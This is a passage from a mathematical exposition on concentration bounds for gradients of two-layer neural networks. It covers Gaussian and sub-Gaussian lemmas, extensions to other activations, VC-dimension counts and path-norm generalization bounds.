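| Ce^(−cτ) | True mean of the remainder | τ ≥ C log(1/δ) |

The chaining term imposes the strictest requirement, and its τ² becomes the log²(1/δ) in the lemma. The factor d enters through both the VC dimension of pairs of half-spaces and the size of the net.

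The lemma requires n ≥ 530·C·d for δ = 0.1 and about 212,000·C·d for δ = 0.01. For comparison, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, which involves no neurons, tends to (1 + √(d/n))² as n and d grow in proportion. *Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Gaussian Observations with Uniform Correlation Decay* (2022) extends this limit to Gaussian entries with weak correlations. The true eigenvalue is 1, so an error of 0.1 requires √(d/n) = √1.1 − 1, or n of about 420d. The coefficients 530 and 420 are similar, but the lemma's is multiplied by C, which is unknown and probably large.

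### Why the rate cannot be better than √(d/n)

Take any neuron w fixed in advance. With probability one, every sample activates exactly one of the neurons w and −w, so

M(w, w) + M(−w, −w) = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

Both matrices on the left have mean I/2, where I is the identity matrix. If both were within δ of their means, the covariance matrix would be within 2δ of I. But its distance from I is about 2√(d/n), so δ must be at least about √(d/n).

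A direct calculation raises this lower bound. About n/2 samples activate w, and their components perpendicular to w are still independent standard Gaussians. Applying the eigenvalue limit to these samples gives an error of √(2d/n) + d/n for M(w, w). At δ = 0.1, any valid bound therefore needs at least about 220d samples in high dimensions, even for one neuron chosen before the data. Letting the neurons depend on the data can raise this requirement only by a constant factor and whatever logarithmic factor is necessary.

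*Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors*, an earlier paper in which weights and inputs exchange roles, shows that n ≥ C d log(1/δ)/δ² is enough for the same matrix. This bound has one logarithm fewer than Lemma 10. The proof smooths the indicators and covers the neurons with a net, but avoids the factor log d that an ordinary net would add.

For a given sample, most small movements of a neuron change the smoothed average very little. The proof replaces the balls of the net with sets of movements that have this small effect, each filling at least half the volume of a ball with radius of order δ². These sets depend on the sample, so a union bound over their centres would not be valid. Instead, the proof moves each centre to a random point in its set and compares this point with one drawn independently of the sample. This comparison multiplies the failure probability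 by a ratio of volumes. The failure probability at each point is e^(−cnδ²) and the total factor is (C/δ)^(Cd), and balancing the two gives the single logarithm.

The logarithm is unnecessary. The fourth step of Lemma 10 treats F as if it were close to τ everywhere, but E(u·x)⁴ = 3, so F is usually much smaller. Let ‖F‖_n = √(P_n(F²)). The distance on the sample between F·1_{w,w'} and F·1_{v,v'} is ‖F‖_n times the distance between the two indicators when each x_i is weighted in proportion to F(x_i)². Haussler's covering bound holds for every weighting, so Dudley's integral gives an expected supremum of at most C·E‖F‖_n·√(d/n). Jensen's inequality gives E‖F‖_n ≤ √3 for every τ.

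The variance in Bousquet's inequality is likewise at most 3/2, instead of τ/2. The total error becomes

C√(d/n) + Cτd/n + Ce^(−cτ).

With τ = C log(1/δ), n ≥ Cd/δ² suffices because δ log(1/δ) is less than 1. This matches the lower bound up to a constant.

With the explicit values from the earlier sections, this sharper argument still requires roughly 30 million samples per dimension at δ = 0.1. Nearly all of that factor comes from the chaining constant and the bound 9.4d on the VC dimension.

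### An earlier proof for wedges

Tan and Vershynin (2017), in *Phase Retrieval via Randomized Kaczmarz*, had already combined pattern counts with chaining for a similar matrix. Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering a vector z from the absolute values |x_i·z|. Their algorithm repeatedly picks one equation at random, takes the missing sign from its current estimate, and projects the estimate onto the corresponding hyperplane. The sign is wrong when x_i lies in the wedge where the estimate and z give different signs. Their convergence proof requires the second-moment matrix of the samples in every narrow wedge to be small.

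The proof first uses the squared pattern count for half-spaces to show that every wedge of angle below α contains at most a fraction 2α/π of the samples. It then ignores the shape of the wedge and uses chaining to bound the second-moment matrix over *every* subset of samples of that size. The bound is of order √α (after scaling the inputs to length √d). This shows that the matrix is small for small α, but not that it is close to its mean.

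Lemma 10 provides the missing accuracy for Gaussian inputs. The matrix for the wedge between w and w' is M(w, w) + M(w', w') − 2M(w, w'), so it is within 4δ of its mean for all wedges at once.

### From the matrix to the gradient

The network a_1σ(w_1·x) − a_2σ(w_2·x), with positive a_1 and a_2, fits the target θ·x exactly when the vectors

h_1 = a_1w_1 − θ and h_2 = a_2w_2 + θ

are both zero. Because a_1 and a_2 are positive, we can move them inside the ReLU. The prediction error at x is then

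r(x) = [σ(a_1w_1·x) − σ(θ·x)] − [σ(a_2w_2·x) − σ(−θ·x)].

Integrating the derivative of the ReLU along the line from θ to a_1w_1 gives

σ(a_1w_1·x) − σ(θ·x) = ∫ 1{(θ + t h_1)·x ≥ 0} (h_1·x) dt, with t from 0 to 1,

and the other bracket has the same form along the line from −θ to a_2w_2. The gradient of the training error for w_1 is a_1 times the sample average of r(x) 1{w_1·x ≥ 0} x. Substituting the integrals turns it into

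a_1 ∫ M(θ + t h_1, w_1) h_1 dt − a_1 ∫ M(−θ + t h_2, w_1) h_2 dt.

The gradient of the true risk is the same expression with EM in place of M. Lemma 10 applies at every t, since the length of a weight vector does not affect its indicator. The two integrals therefore differ from their means by at most δ‖h_1‖ and δ‖h_2‖. This proves Lemma 11 of the paper: with the same probability as in Lemma 10, and for all weights with a_1, a_2 > 0, the gradient error for w_1 is at most

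a_1 δ (‖h_1‖ + ‖h_2‖),

and the error for w_2 is the same with a_2 in place of a_1. Even a single gradient step uses the bound on M at a continuum of vectors θ + t h_1, which themselves depend on the data.

The error bounds for the output weights follow from those for the hidden weights. For both the training error and the true risk, the inner product of w_1 with the gradient for w_1 equals a_1 times the derivative with respect to a_1. The error in that derivative is therefore at most ‖w_1‖ δ (‖h_1‖ + ‖h_2‖).

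### Convergence on a fixed dataset

Tinaz and colleagues use these bounds to prove that gradient descent on both layers learns θ from the same n ≥ Cd samples at every step. With probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cd) over the data and the initial weights, ‖h_1‖² + ‖h_2‖² decreases geometrically after an initial period whose length grows with log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the initial weights.

The order of n cannot be lower, because fewer than d values of a linear function do not determine the function. Linear regression would recover θ exactly from d samples, so the theorem's purpose is to help us understand how the network trains.

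The proof is difficult because the true risk has infinitely many stationary points that are not solutions. They have the form a_1w_1 = (c + 1)θ and a_2w_2 = cθ, with c > 0 or c < −1. Both neurons then point in the same direction, and the network is correct on one half-space and outputs 0 on the other. The risk has no direction of negative curvature at these points, so negative curvature cannot help gradient descent escape them. The proof shows that the training path avoids them, in three phases.

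During alignment, w_1 turns to within 9° of θ, and w_2 to within 9° of −θ. During growth, the output weights increase to at least √‖θ‖/4. In both phases, a gradient error below a fixed small multiple of a_1‖θ‖ or a_2‖θ‖ is enough.

The final phase, local refinement, needs the full strength of Lemma 11. Let L be the true risk. While the angle between w_1 and w_2 exceeds 90°, the squared length of the gradient of L is at least 0.05 min(a_1², a_2²) L. The paper also shows, by plotting a function of one angle, that ‖h_1‖² + ‖h_2‖² ≤ 20L in this region. By Lemma 11, the squared gradient error is then at most Cδ²‖θ‖L.

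An exact gradient step would reduce L by a fixed fraction, and the error adds back at most a fraction of L proportional to δ². If δ is a small enough constant, L therefore converges geometrically to zero. The factor log²(1/δ)/δ² is also constant, so the theorem requires only n ≥ Cd.

The proof also requires ‖w_1‖² and a_1² to stay close to each other, and the same scaling controls their difference. The difference would be constant if the steps were infinitesimal, but each finite step changes it slightly. The change is at most a constant times ‖h_1‖² + ‖h_2‖², so the sum of all changes stays finite over infinitely many steps.

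*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), which studies the XOR problem, uses a pointwise bound on the gradient instead. With minibatches of m ≥ d log²d samples, it bounds the gradient error for any one neuron with output weight a by |a| log(d) √(d/m). This follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each coordinate, so it needs no VC dimension or chaining. But it requires the neuron to be independent of the minibatch, and the error doesn't shrink as the network approaches a solution. Lemma 10, by contrast, applies once to the whole training run, so its failure probability doesn't grow with the number of steps.

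### What the convergence theorem requires

The constant in n ≥ Cd is far too large to be practical. The refinement phase needs δ of order 0.001, which takes tens of millions of samples per dimension before including the constant of Lemma 10. The alignment phase needs far more. With K = 65/tan 9°, or about 410, the proof requires a gradient error of at most 1/(4e^(2K)), about 10⁻³⁵⁷, relative to a_1‖θ‖/2. Uniform accuracy at that level would take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ samples per dimension, by the lower bound on M.

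The theorem also requires the initial scale ρ to be at most √‖θ‖/(8e^(2K)). For ‖θ‖ = 1, this bound is smaller than the smallest positive standard 64-bit floating-point number.

These values are loose because the proof uses the largest possible noise and the smallest possible signal over the whole alignment phase, although both are proportional to the current a_1. In the paper's experiments, which mostly follow the true risk with d = 100, networks with suitable signs converge from weights 10⁻⁸ times the default size.

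The signs matter because the theorem assumes that one output weight starts positive and the other negative. With random signs, the two output weights have the same sign half of the time, and gradient descent then gets stuck in the experiments. The theorem also covers only two neurons, although some experiments use more.

The labels here are exact values of θ·x. If they contained independent noise e_i, the gradient for w_1 would gain the term −(a_1/n) Σ_i e_i 1{w_1·x_i ≥ 0} x_i. This term does not become zero when h_1 = h_2 = 0, so gradient descent would generally stop at a distance from θ that depends on the noise and on d/n.

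Lemma 10 uses the Gaussian assumption mainly for the tails of (u·x)², while the analysis of the three phases depends on exact Gaussian formulas for the risk and its gradient. Gaussian inputs are therefore much easier to replace in the concentration bound than in the convergence theorem.

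## Extending the proof to other activations and non-Gaussian data

Margalit Glasgow and Joan Bruna prove a counterpart of Lemma 10 for sub-Gaussian data in an appendix to *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, posted in May 2026 and revised in November. Their Lemma 15 covers only half-spaces, and Lemma 18 extends it to other activations by writing the activation's derivative as a mixture of step functions.

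### Half-spaces with multipliers

The data are n ≥ d independent pairs (x_i, y_i), and the label y may depend on the input x in any way. The label and every projection u·x onto a unit vector u must be sub-Gaussian with scale κ, which here means E exp(y²/κ²) ≤ 2 and E exp((u·x)²/κ²) ≤ 2. Let H be a half-space, with its boundary anywhere, or an intersection of two half-spaces. Lemma 15 covers five kinds of functions:

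1_H(x), (u·x)1_H(x), (u·x)(v·x)1_H(x), y1_H(x) and y(u·x)1_H(x).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample averages of all these functions differ from their true means by at most

K(1 + κ)² √(d/n) log(2d/δ),

for all H and all unit vectors u and v at once. The same bound holds for the average of y². Here δ is the failure probability, whereas in Lemma 10 it was the accuracy. K, like C in Lemma 10, is an unspecified constant whose value can change.

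The functions (u·x)(v·x)1_H give the matrix M(w, w') when H is the set where both neurons are on. The functions y(u·x)1_H give the other term of the gradient, (1/n) Σ_i y_i 1{w·x_i ≥ 0} x_i. Lemma 10 applies to this term only if it reduces to M, which requires exactly linear labels, while Lemma 15 allows noisy labels and nonlinear targets.

Standard Gaussian inputs have κ = 1.63, so (1 + κ)² is about 7. Inputs with independent ±1 coordinates have a κ no larger than the Gaussian value. But other distributions with the same second moments can have a much larger κ. If x is √d times a randomly chosen standard basis vector, then κ² = d/ln(d + 1), and (1 + κ)² is about 170 for d = 1,000. The lemma is therefore much weaker for these one-hot inputs.

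### Reweighting the sample

The proof first fixes u and v, so the multiplier of the indicator, for example a = (u·x)(v·x), is a single function and only H varies. The earlier argument, with d + 1 in place of d, shows that the intersections have VC dimension below 9.4(d + 1). This bounds the covering numbers of the indicators 1_H, but the proof needs such a bound for the functions a1_H, and a can be arbitrarily large.

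The proof uses the reweighting that removed the logarithm from Lemma 10. Only samples that lie in exactly one of H and H' contribute to the distance between a1_H and a1_H'. If sample i, where the multiplier equals a_i, gets the weight a_i²/Σ_j a_j², then

‖a1_H − a1_H'‖_n = ‖a‖_n · ‖1_H − 1_H'‖_weighted.

For example, suppose a equals 1, 2 and 2 at three samples, and H and H' disagree only at the second. The squared distance on the left is 4/3. On the right, ‖a‖_n² is 3 and the second sample has weight 4/9, so their product is also 4/3.

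The functions a1_H therefore have a cover at scale η‖a‖_n with at most (K/η)^(Kd) elements, however large a is. As before, Dudley's integral and Jensen's inequality bound the expected largest deviation over H, by K√(d/n) √(P(a²)), where √(P(a²)) is the root mean square of the multiplier a. The argument also works if a includes the label, because the weights depend only on the numbers a_i.

### Tails and directions

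The next step turns the bound on the expectation into a high-probability bound. Each multiplier contains at most two sub-Gaussian factors, so it is sub-exponential with scale K(1 + κ)². Adamczak's inequality therefore applies without an explicit cap on the multipliers.

Only the directions u and v still need a net, and Glasgow and Bruna apply the inequality at each pair of net points, as described earlier. A failure probability of 4e^(−q) for each pair and each of the five kinds of functions, with q = 2d ln 9 + ln(40/δ), adds up to at most δ/2. Writing t = ln(8/δ), the bound for all H, u and v is

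K(1 + κ)² [√((d + t)/n) + (d + t) log(2n)/n].

Bernstein's inequality handles the average of y² with the remaining δ/2. Replacing the expression in brackets by √(d/n) log(2d/δ) completes the proof.

No step requires a density, symmetry or independent coordinates.

Adamczak's theorem also allows tails of the form exp(−s^α) with α < 1, so the method can handle heavier-tailed inputs, but it needs many more samples. If the projections u·x are only sub-exponential, their squares have α = 1/2, and the second term in the bound grows to order d² log²(2n)/n. This term falls below √(d/n) only when n is of order d³ log⁴ n, compared with d log² n for sub-Gaussian inputs.

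### Activations as mixtures of steps

For an activation other than ReLU, the gradient contains σ'(w·x) in place of the indicator. Suppose σ' is differentiable and tends to A as z goes to −∞. Then

σ'(z) = A + ∫ σ''(s) 1{z ≥ s} ds,

where s runs over all real numbers, because the indicator keeps only the part of the integral with s ≤ z. This writes σ' as a constant plus a weighted mixture of step functions. The total weight T = ∫|σ''(s)| ds is the *total variation* of σ', which is the total distance that σ'(z) moves up and down as z goes from −∞ to ∞. If σ' jumps, the mixture has a single step at the jump with weight equal to its height.

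The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so T = 1. The derivative of the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1/4 and falls back to 0, so T = 1/2. The derivative of tanh rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so T = 2. In the table, Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

| Activation | Values that σ'(z) passes through | Total variation of σ' | Total variation of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 1 | 1 | Infinite |
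| Softplus, ln(1 + e^z) | 0, 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| GELU, zΦ(z) | 0, −0.13, 1.13, 1 | 1.52 | Infinite |
| Sigmoid | 0, 1/4, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| tanh | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sine | Oscillates between −1 and 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| z² | −∞ to ∞ | Infinite | Infinite |

Substituting z = w·x into the mixture gives

y(u·x)σ'(w·x) = A y(u·x) + ∫ σ''(s) y(u·x) 1{w·x ≥ s} ds.

Lemma 15 covers every function under the integral, with H = {x : w·x ≥ s}. If each function deviates from its mean by at most Δ, the left side deviates by at most (|A| + T)Δ. Changing from ReLU to tanh therefore at most doubles the bound, and changing to the sigmoid halves it. Lemma 15 needs half-spaces with arbitrary boundaries because the mixture uses nonzero thresholds s even when the neuron has no bias. Allowing arbitrary boundaries also extends the result to neurons with a bias.

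The gradient also contains products σ'(w·x)(u·x)σ(w'·x), because the prediction error includes the outputs of other neurons. To reduce these to half-spaces, Lemma 18 writes the output as an integral of the derivative:

σ(w'·x) = σ(0) + (w'·x) ∫ σ'(r w'·x) dr, with r from 0 to 1.

The product now contains two factors of σ', and expanding both gives intersections of two half-spaces. Lemma 18 also divides the product by 1 + ‖w'‖. With v = w'/‖w'‖, the result is a mixture of functions (u·x)1_H with total weight at most |σ(0)|(|A| + T) and functions (u·x)(v·x)1_H with total weight at most (|A| + T)². These bounds are 1/4 and 1/4 for the sigmoid, and 0 and 4 for tanh. For ReLU, the sample average of the normalised product is uᵀM(w, w')v times ‖w'‖/(1 + ‖w'‖), so the reduction recovers the matrix from the Gaussian proof.

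The normalisation is necessary for ReLU because doubling w' doubles the deviation, so the supremum over unrestricted weights would be infinite. Sigmoid and tanh don't need it, since σ itself has finite total variation and one can expand it directly into steps. Lemma 18 does this for products of prediction errors,

(σ(w·x) − y)(σ(w'·x) − y).

For the sigmoid, the deviation of such a product is at most the largest deviation of 1_H, plus twice that of y1_H, plus that of y². ReLU, softplus and GELU are unbounded, so this part of the lemma does not apply to them.

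### Excluded activations

The uniform bound fails for the sine with unrestricted weights, so no proof can extend it to that case. If the inputs are one-dimensional with a symmetric density, then x cos(wx), the derivative of sin(wx) in w, has mean zero for every w. But with probability one, some w makes cos(wx_i) as close as we like to the sign of x_i for all samples at once. The sample average of x cos(wx) is then close to the average of |x_i|, which is about 0.8 for standard Gaussian inputs, so the uniform deviation stays near 0.8 or above however large n is.

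For z², the only problem is the length of w, since σ'(w·x) = 2w·x grows with it. Glasgow and Bruna treat weights on the unit sphere separately. In that case, they assume that σ and its first three derivatives have bounded fourth moments at sub-Gaussian inputs, which allows polynomials, and they use standard net arguments instead of Lemma 18 for the concentration bounds.

Lemma 18 formally excludes ReLU because it requires σ to be differentiable, but the proofs of the two gradient bounds work for ReLU if we set σ'(0) = 1. The paper's main theorem excludes ReLU because its proof tracks how small errors in the weights develop during training, and a small change to a ReLU neuron near w = 0 can completely change its direction. For unrestricted weights, the theorem assumes that σ, σ' and σ'' all have bounded variation, as they do for sigmoid and tanh. Softplus is allowed only if training uses the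 true loss.

### Averages over random neurons

Lemma 18 also bounds the error from replacing an infinitely wide network by m random neurons z_1, ..., z_m. This part needs neither pattern counts nor nets. Let

D(x) = (1/m) Σ_i σ(z_i·x) − E_z σ(z·x)

be the resulting error in the output at x. The corresponding error in the gradient for a neuron w, in direction u, is E_x[σ'(w·x)(u·x)D(x)]. If |σ'| ≤ C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by KCκ √(E_x D(x)²), which does not depend on w or u. One random quantity therefore controls the error for all neurons and directions.

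The mean of E_x D(x)² is the variance of an average of m independent terms, so it is of order 1/m. The final bound is KC²κ²κ_z √(log(2/δ)/m), with no factor of √d, where κ_z is the sub-Gaussian scale of the length of a random neuron. The argument works because the expectation over x smooths the functions before they are averaged, whereas an average over data evaluates them at individual samples.

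### The missing log d

Lemma 15 has a factor log(2d/δ), but the bounds in Lemma 18 have only log(2/δ), although three of the four rely on Lemma 15. The proof applies Lemma 15 with failure probability δ/4 and states that replacing log(2/δ) by log(8/δ) changes only constants. But Lemma 15 actually gives log(8d/δ), and its ratio to log(2/δ) grows with d. The numerical difference is modest, since log(2d/δ) is only 1.9 times log(2/δ) at d = 100 and δ = 0.01.

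The extra log d comes from the last simplification in the proof of Lemma 15. The net makes q proportional to d, which produces the term d log(2n)/n. The ratio of this term to √(d/n) is √(d/n) log(2n). For d ≥ 4, the ratio is largest at n = d, where it equals log(2d). It falls below 1 once n exceeds d log²(2n), which is about 1,200 samples for d = 20. The proof therefore supports dropping log d when n is at least a constant multiple of d log²(2d).

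For smaller n, it still supports the bound on products of prediction errors. The multipliers in these products are 1 and y, so the bound needs no net and q does not grow with d. The two gradient bounds do use the net, and Adamczak's inequality does not remove the logarithm from them.

The bounds in Lemma 18 are correct, but in the version dated 13 November 2026 they still do not follow from Lemma 15 as printed. They can be proved by capping the multiplier, as in the Gaussian proof. With a cap of K(1 + κ)² log(en/d), applying Bousquet's inequality to the capped part adds a term of order d log(en/d)/n, which is at most 1.3√(d/n) for every n ≥ d. If K is large enough, the true mean of the excess over the cap is also of order √(d/n), and reweighting keeps the cap out of the expected supremum.

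The mismatch doesn't affect the main theorem, which takes δ to be a power of 1/n. Since n ≥ d, including log d then changes the bound by at most a constant factor. The sampling error ε_n used in the theorem is also stated inconsistently. The main text defines it with a factor log(dn), while Lemma 19, which is meant to establish it, has log²(dn). Lemma 18 gives a single logarithm, which supports the main text's definition.

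### Replacing the true loss throughout training

Glasgow and Bruna compare a network of m neurons, trained in finite steps on the same n samples throughout, with an infinitely wide network trained continuously on the true loss. Their theorem bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs for all time.

During training, each neuron moves along the negative gradient of the loss. For a neuron w, this gradient is an average over the network's neurons w' of the functions in Lemma 18. Replacing the true loss with its average over n samples therefore changes the velocity of any neuron by at most 2ε_n(1 + average of ‖w'‖), where ε_n is of order √(d/n) log(dn). This bound holds for all neurons and all networks at once. *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (Guillin, Nectoux and Stos, 2026) avoids the need for such a bound by studying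 stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once.

These velocity errors accumulate. The theorem assumes that the excess loss L_t of the idealised network decays fast enough for ∫√L_t dt to be finite. The bound on the squared difference between the outputs then contains a term of order √ε_n, or (d/n)^(1/4) up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that grows exponentially in this integral. Halving this term takes about 16 times as many samples, so the guarantee for training is much weaker than the concentration bound it relies on.

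The table compares Lemma 15 with the Gaussian result, after solving the sample requirement of Lemma 10 for the error.

| | Lemma 10, Tinaz and colleagues | Lemma 15, Glasgow and Bruna |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Standard Gaussian | Sub-Gaussian with scale κ |
| Labels | None in the lemma | Sub-Gaussian, with any dependence on the input |
| Boundaries of half-spaces | Through the origin | Anywhere |
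| Control of large values | Explicit cap | Adamczak's inequality |
| Error | Order √(d/n) log(n/d) | K(1 + κ)² √(d/n) log(2d/δ) |
| Failure probability | 3e^(−cd) | Any chosen δ |

A proof that needs an exponentially small failure probability should start from the bound in Lemma 15 before the final simplification. With t of order d, that bound is still of order √(d/n) + d log(2n)/n. The simplified bound has an extra factor of about d when δ = e^(−d), the choice that matches the failure probability of Lemma 10, because the logarithm is then about d.

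## From one neuron to a network of any width

The bounds so far cover one neuron or a pair, but the loss of a network depends on all m of its neurons. There are two ways to extend them. One counts the patterns that all the neurons can produce together, which gives a bound that grows with the number of weights. The other limits the size of the weights and gives a bound that does not depend on m.

### Counting the patterns of a whole network

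A joint pattern of m neurons is a list of m single-neuron patterns, so n points admit at most Π(n)^m joint patterns. This bound is easiest to use for a threshold network, in which each hidden neuron outputs only its indicator and the output unit applies another half-space indicator to the m hidden outputs.

Take 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and n = 60,000 samples, the dimensions of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. With a bias, each hidden neuron has at most (en/785)^785 patterns, whose natural logarithm is 4,189. For 100 neurons the logarithm is 418,900. Once the hidden patterns are fixed, the output unit receives n fixed vectors of 100 zeros and ones, so it adds at most (en/101)^101 patterns, with logarithm 746. Symmetrisation and Massart's lemma then bound the expected uniform deviation by

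2 √(2 · 419,700 / 60,000) ≈ 7.5.

Two frequencies can differ by at most 1, so this bound is vacuous. Subtracting 1/2 from every output halves it to 3.7, which is still vacuous. Bringing the original bound down to 0.1 would take about 9.4 × 10⁸ samples, or 12,000 per weight. The subtraction reduces this to 2.1 × 10⁸ samples.

Better constants could not make the bound useful at n = 60,000. If the inputs come from a density, any 784 samples lie on a hyperplane that contains no other sample. Two hidden neurons can have boundaries parallel to this hyperplane, one just on each side. Their outputs differ only in the thin slab between the boundaries, so output weights of +1 and −1 pick out exactly those 784 samples. The 100 hidden neurons can form 50 such pairs, which together pick out 39,200 samples. The network then outputs 1 on 65% of the data, but the true frequency of that output can be made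 as close to zero as we like by narrowing the slabs. The uniform deviation is therefore at least 0.65 for every dataset of this size.

Eric Baum published this construction in 1988. It also shows that the network shatters 78,400 points in general position, because one of the two classes always has at most 39,200 members, and the output unit can reverse its answer if that class has label 0. The VC dimension of the whole network is therefore at least 78,400, just below its total of 78,601 weights and biases. The joint count falls below 2^n at about n = 914,000, so the VC dimension is less than that.

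Baum and Haussler (1989) used this kind of count to derive a rule for choosing the size of a network in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*. If a threshold network with N units and p weights and biases correctly classifies a fraction 1 − ε/2 of n training examples, and n is at least of order (p/ε) log(N/ε), then it almost certainly classifies a fraction 1 − ε of new examples correctly. The required n grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because the theorem concerns only networks with small training error. For a classifier with true error ε, the number of training errors has variance only about nε, so the chance that it makes half the expected number of errors is of order exp(−cnε). Baum and Haussler also proved that with fewer than order p/ε examples, any learning algorithm for networks with one hidden layer fails on some distributions.

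### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

A ReLU network needs a further step because the joint pattern does not determine its hidden outputs. But for a fixed joint pattern, f(x_i) is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights, a sum of terms a_j (w_j·x_i). Results from algebraic geometry bound the number of sign patterns that n such polynomials can produce.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) carried out this count for any depth in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. For L layers, including the output layer, they proved that the VC dimension is at most of order pL log p, and they constructed networks for which it is of order pL log(p/L). The same bounds hold for the VC-subgraph dimension, so they apply to the real-valued output as well as to its sign. For 784 inputs and 100 ReLU neurons, their explicit formula gives an upper bound of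 2.1 million. This is about twice the bound for threshold units, because the hidden weights enter the count through both the hidden patterns and the output polynomials.

For one hidden layer, the order is p log p. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) collects the sources for this. It partly credits the lower bound to the construction of Bartlett and colleagues, but their theorem requires L to exceed an unspecified constant. A safer derivation starts from the known lower bound of order p log p for threshold networks with one hidden layer. On any finite set of points, the difference of two steep ReLU neurons,

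σ(z/η + 1) − σ(z/η),

equals the step function 1{z ≥ 0} once η is small enough, so a ReLU network of twice the width can copy a threshold network.

Later work has not changed these orders. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) proves lower bounds for networks that mix threshold and linear neurons, across a wide range of rectangular architectures, whereas the earlier constructions needed carefully placed connections. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) cites the upper bound of order pL log p as an improvement, at fixed depth, on an older quadratic bound.

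### Limiting the path norm

The path norm of a network is

Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖.

Because σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c ≥ 0, we can move the length of each w_j into its output weight. With unit vectors v_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ and coefficients c_j = a_j‖w_j‖, the network becomes f(x) = Σ_j c_j σ(v_j·x), and the path norm is Σ_j |c_j|. (Neurons with w_j = 0 output zero, so we can drop them.)

Write D(g) = P_n g − Pg for the deviation of a function g. It is linear in g, so

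|D(f)| = |Σ_j c_j D(σ(v_j·x))| ≤ Σ_j |c_j| · sup over unit v of |D(σ(v·x))|.

For path norm at most B, the right side is at most B times the supremum for a single neuron. A single neuron with output weight B or −B comes as close to this value as we like, so over all networks of path norm at most B and any width,

sup over f of |D(f)| = B · sup over unit v of |D(σ(v·x))|.

Each of these networks is B times a weighted average of neurons and their negatives, so together they form B times the convex hull of those functions. A linear function's value at a weighted average is at most its largest value at the points averaged. Adding neurons therefore enlarges the set of functions without increasing the largest deviation.

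The argument works for any linear quantity, including the sum with random signs. For inputs of length at most R, contraction gave an expected deviation of at most 4R/√n for one neuron with a unit weight vector. For networks, this bound becomes 4BR/√n, regardless of the number of neurons. With B = 10, R = 1 and n = 60,000, it is about 0.16.

Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, controls the path norm. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

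a_j² + ‖w_j‖² ≥ 2 |a_j| ‖w_j‖,

and equality holds after rescaling the two factors to equal size, which leaves the function unchanged. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) use this in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* to show that the smallest sum of squares that represents a given function is exactly twice its smallest path norm. One can also penalise a path norm directly, as *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) does for least-squares regression with powers of the ReLU.

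Step functions and sigmoids do not scale with ‖w_j‖, so this norm has no meaning for them, but the convex-hull argument still works with the coefficients a_j. The deviation of Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x) is at most Σ_j |a_j| times the largest deviation of one neuron. For step functions, the largest deviation of one neuron is the uniform deviation of half-spaces, which is of order √(d/n).

### The squared loss and pairs of neurons

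The squared loss is not linear in f, but expanding it gives terms to which the argument applies:

D(½(f − y)²) = ½D(f²) − D(yf) + ½D(y²).

The square of f contains all pairs of neurons:

D(f²) = Σ_j Σ_k c_j c_k D(σ(v_j·x) σ(v_k·x)).

Writing each ReLU as an indicator times v·x turns the sample average of σ(v·x)σ(v'·x) into vᵀM(v, v')v'. If M is within δ of its mean for all pairs of unit vectors, each deviation in the double sum is at most δ, and therefore

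|D(f²)| ≤ (Σ_j |c_j|)² δ ≤ B²δ.

The middle term is linear in f, so |D(yf)| is at most B times the largest deviation of yσ(v·x) over unit vectors v. The last term does not involve the network.

Lemma 15 covers all three terms for sub-Gaussian data. Let Δ be its bound, which is of order √(d/n) up to a logarithm. The products of two neurons, the products of label and neuron, and the squared label all deviate from their means by at most Δ. For every network with path norm at most B, of any width, the training error therefore differs from the true risk by at most

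½(B² + 2B + 1)Δ = ½(1 + B)²Δ.

This is a calculation from Lemma 15, not a theorem quoted from the paper.

For Gaussian inputs and exact linear labels y = θ·x, Lemma 10 is enough. The label term is θᵀM(v, v)v, with deviation at most ‖θ‖δ. The average of y² is θᵀ(M(w, w) + M(−w, −w))θ, which deviates by at most 2‖θ‖²δ. The total is

½(B² + 2B‖θ‖ + 2‖θ‖²)δ.

The two-neuron network that represents θ exactly has path norm 2‖θ‖, and at B = 2‖θ‖ the bound is 5‖θ‖²δ, even though this network's training error and true risk are both zero. For two neurons with positive a_1 and a_2, we can get a tighter bound by squaring the Gaussian proof's integral formula for the prediction error. Every product then has the form h_iᵀM h_k, so the deviation is at most ½δ(‖h_1‖ + ‖h_2‖)², which is zero at the exact solution.

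The proof needs M(v, v') for different v and v', because bounding the deviation of each squared neuron σ(v·x)² does not bound the deviation of f² over the convex hull. The deviation of f² is quadratic in the coefficients, so it can be larger at an average of neurons than at any one of them. For example, if two neurons have D(σ(v_1·x)²) = D(σ(v_2·x)²) = 0 but D(σ(v_1·x)σ(v_2·x)) = δ, then the square of their average has deviation δ/2.

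For inputs in the unit ball, we can replace δ in the pair term with Bach's bound for products of two neurons. The expected largest deviation of f² is then at most 16B²/√n, which doesn't depend on d.

### Which norms are enough

Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. He considered sigmoid networks with one hidden layer in which the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most A. For any width, the probability of misclassification exceeds an estimate from the training data by at most A³√(log d / n), apart from factors logarithmic in A and n.

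For ReLU networks, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro use the sum over all paths from an input coordinate through a neuron to the output,

φ = Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖₁,

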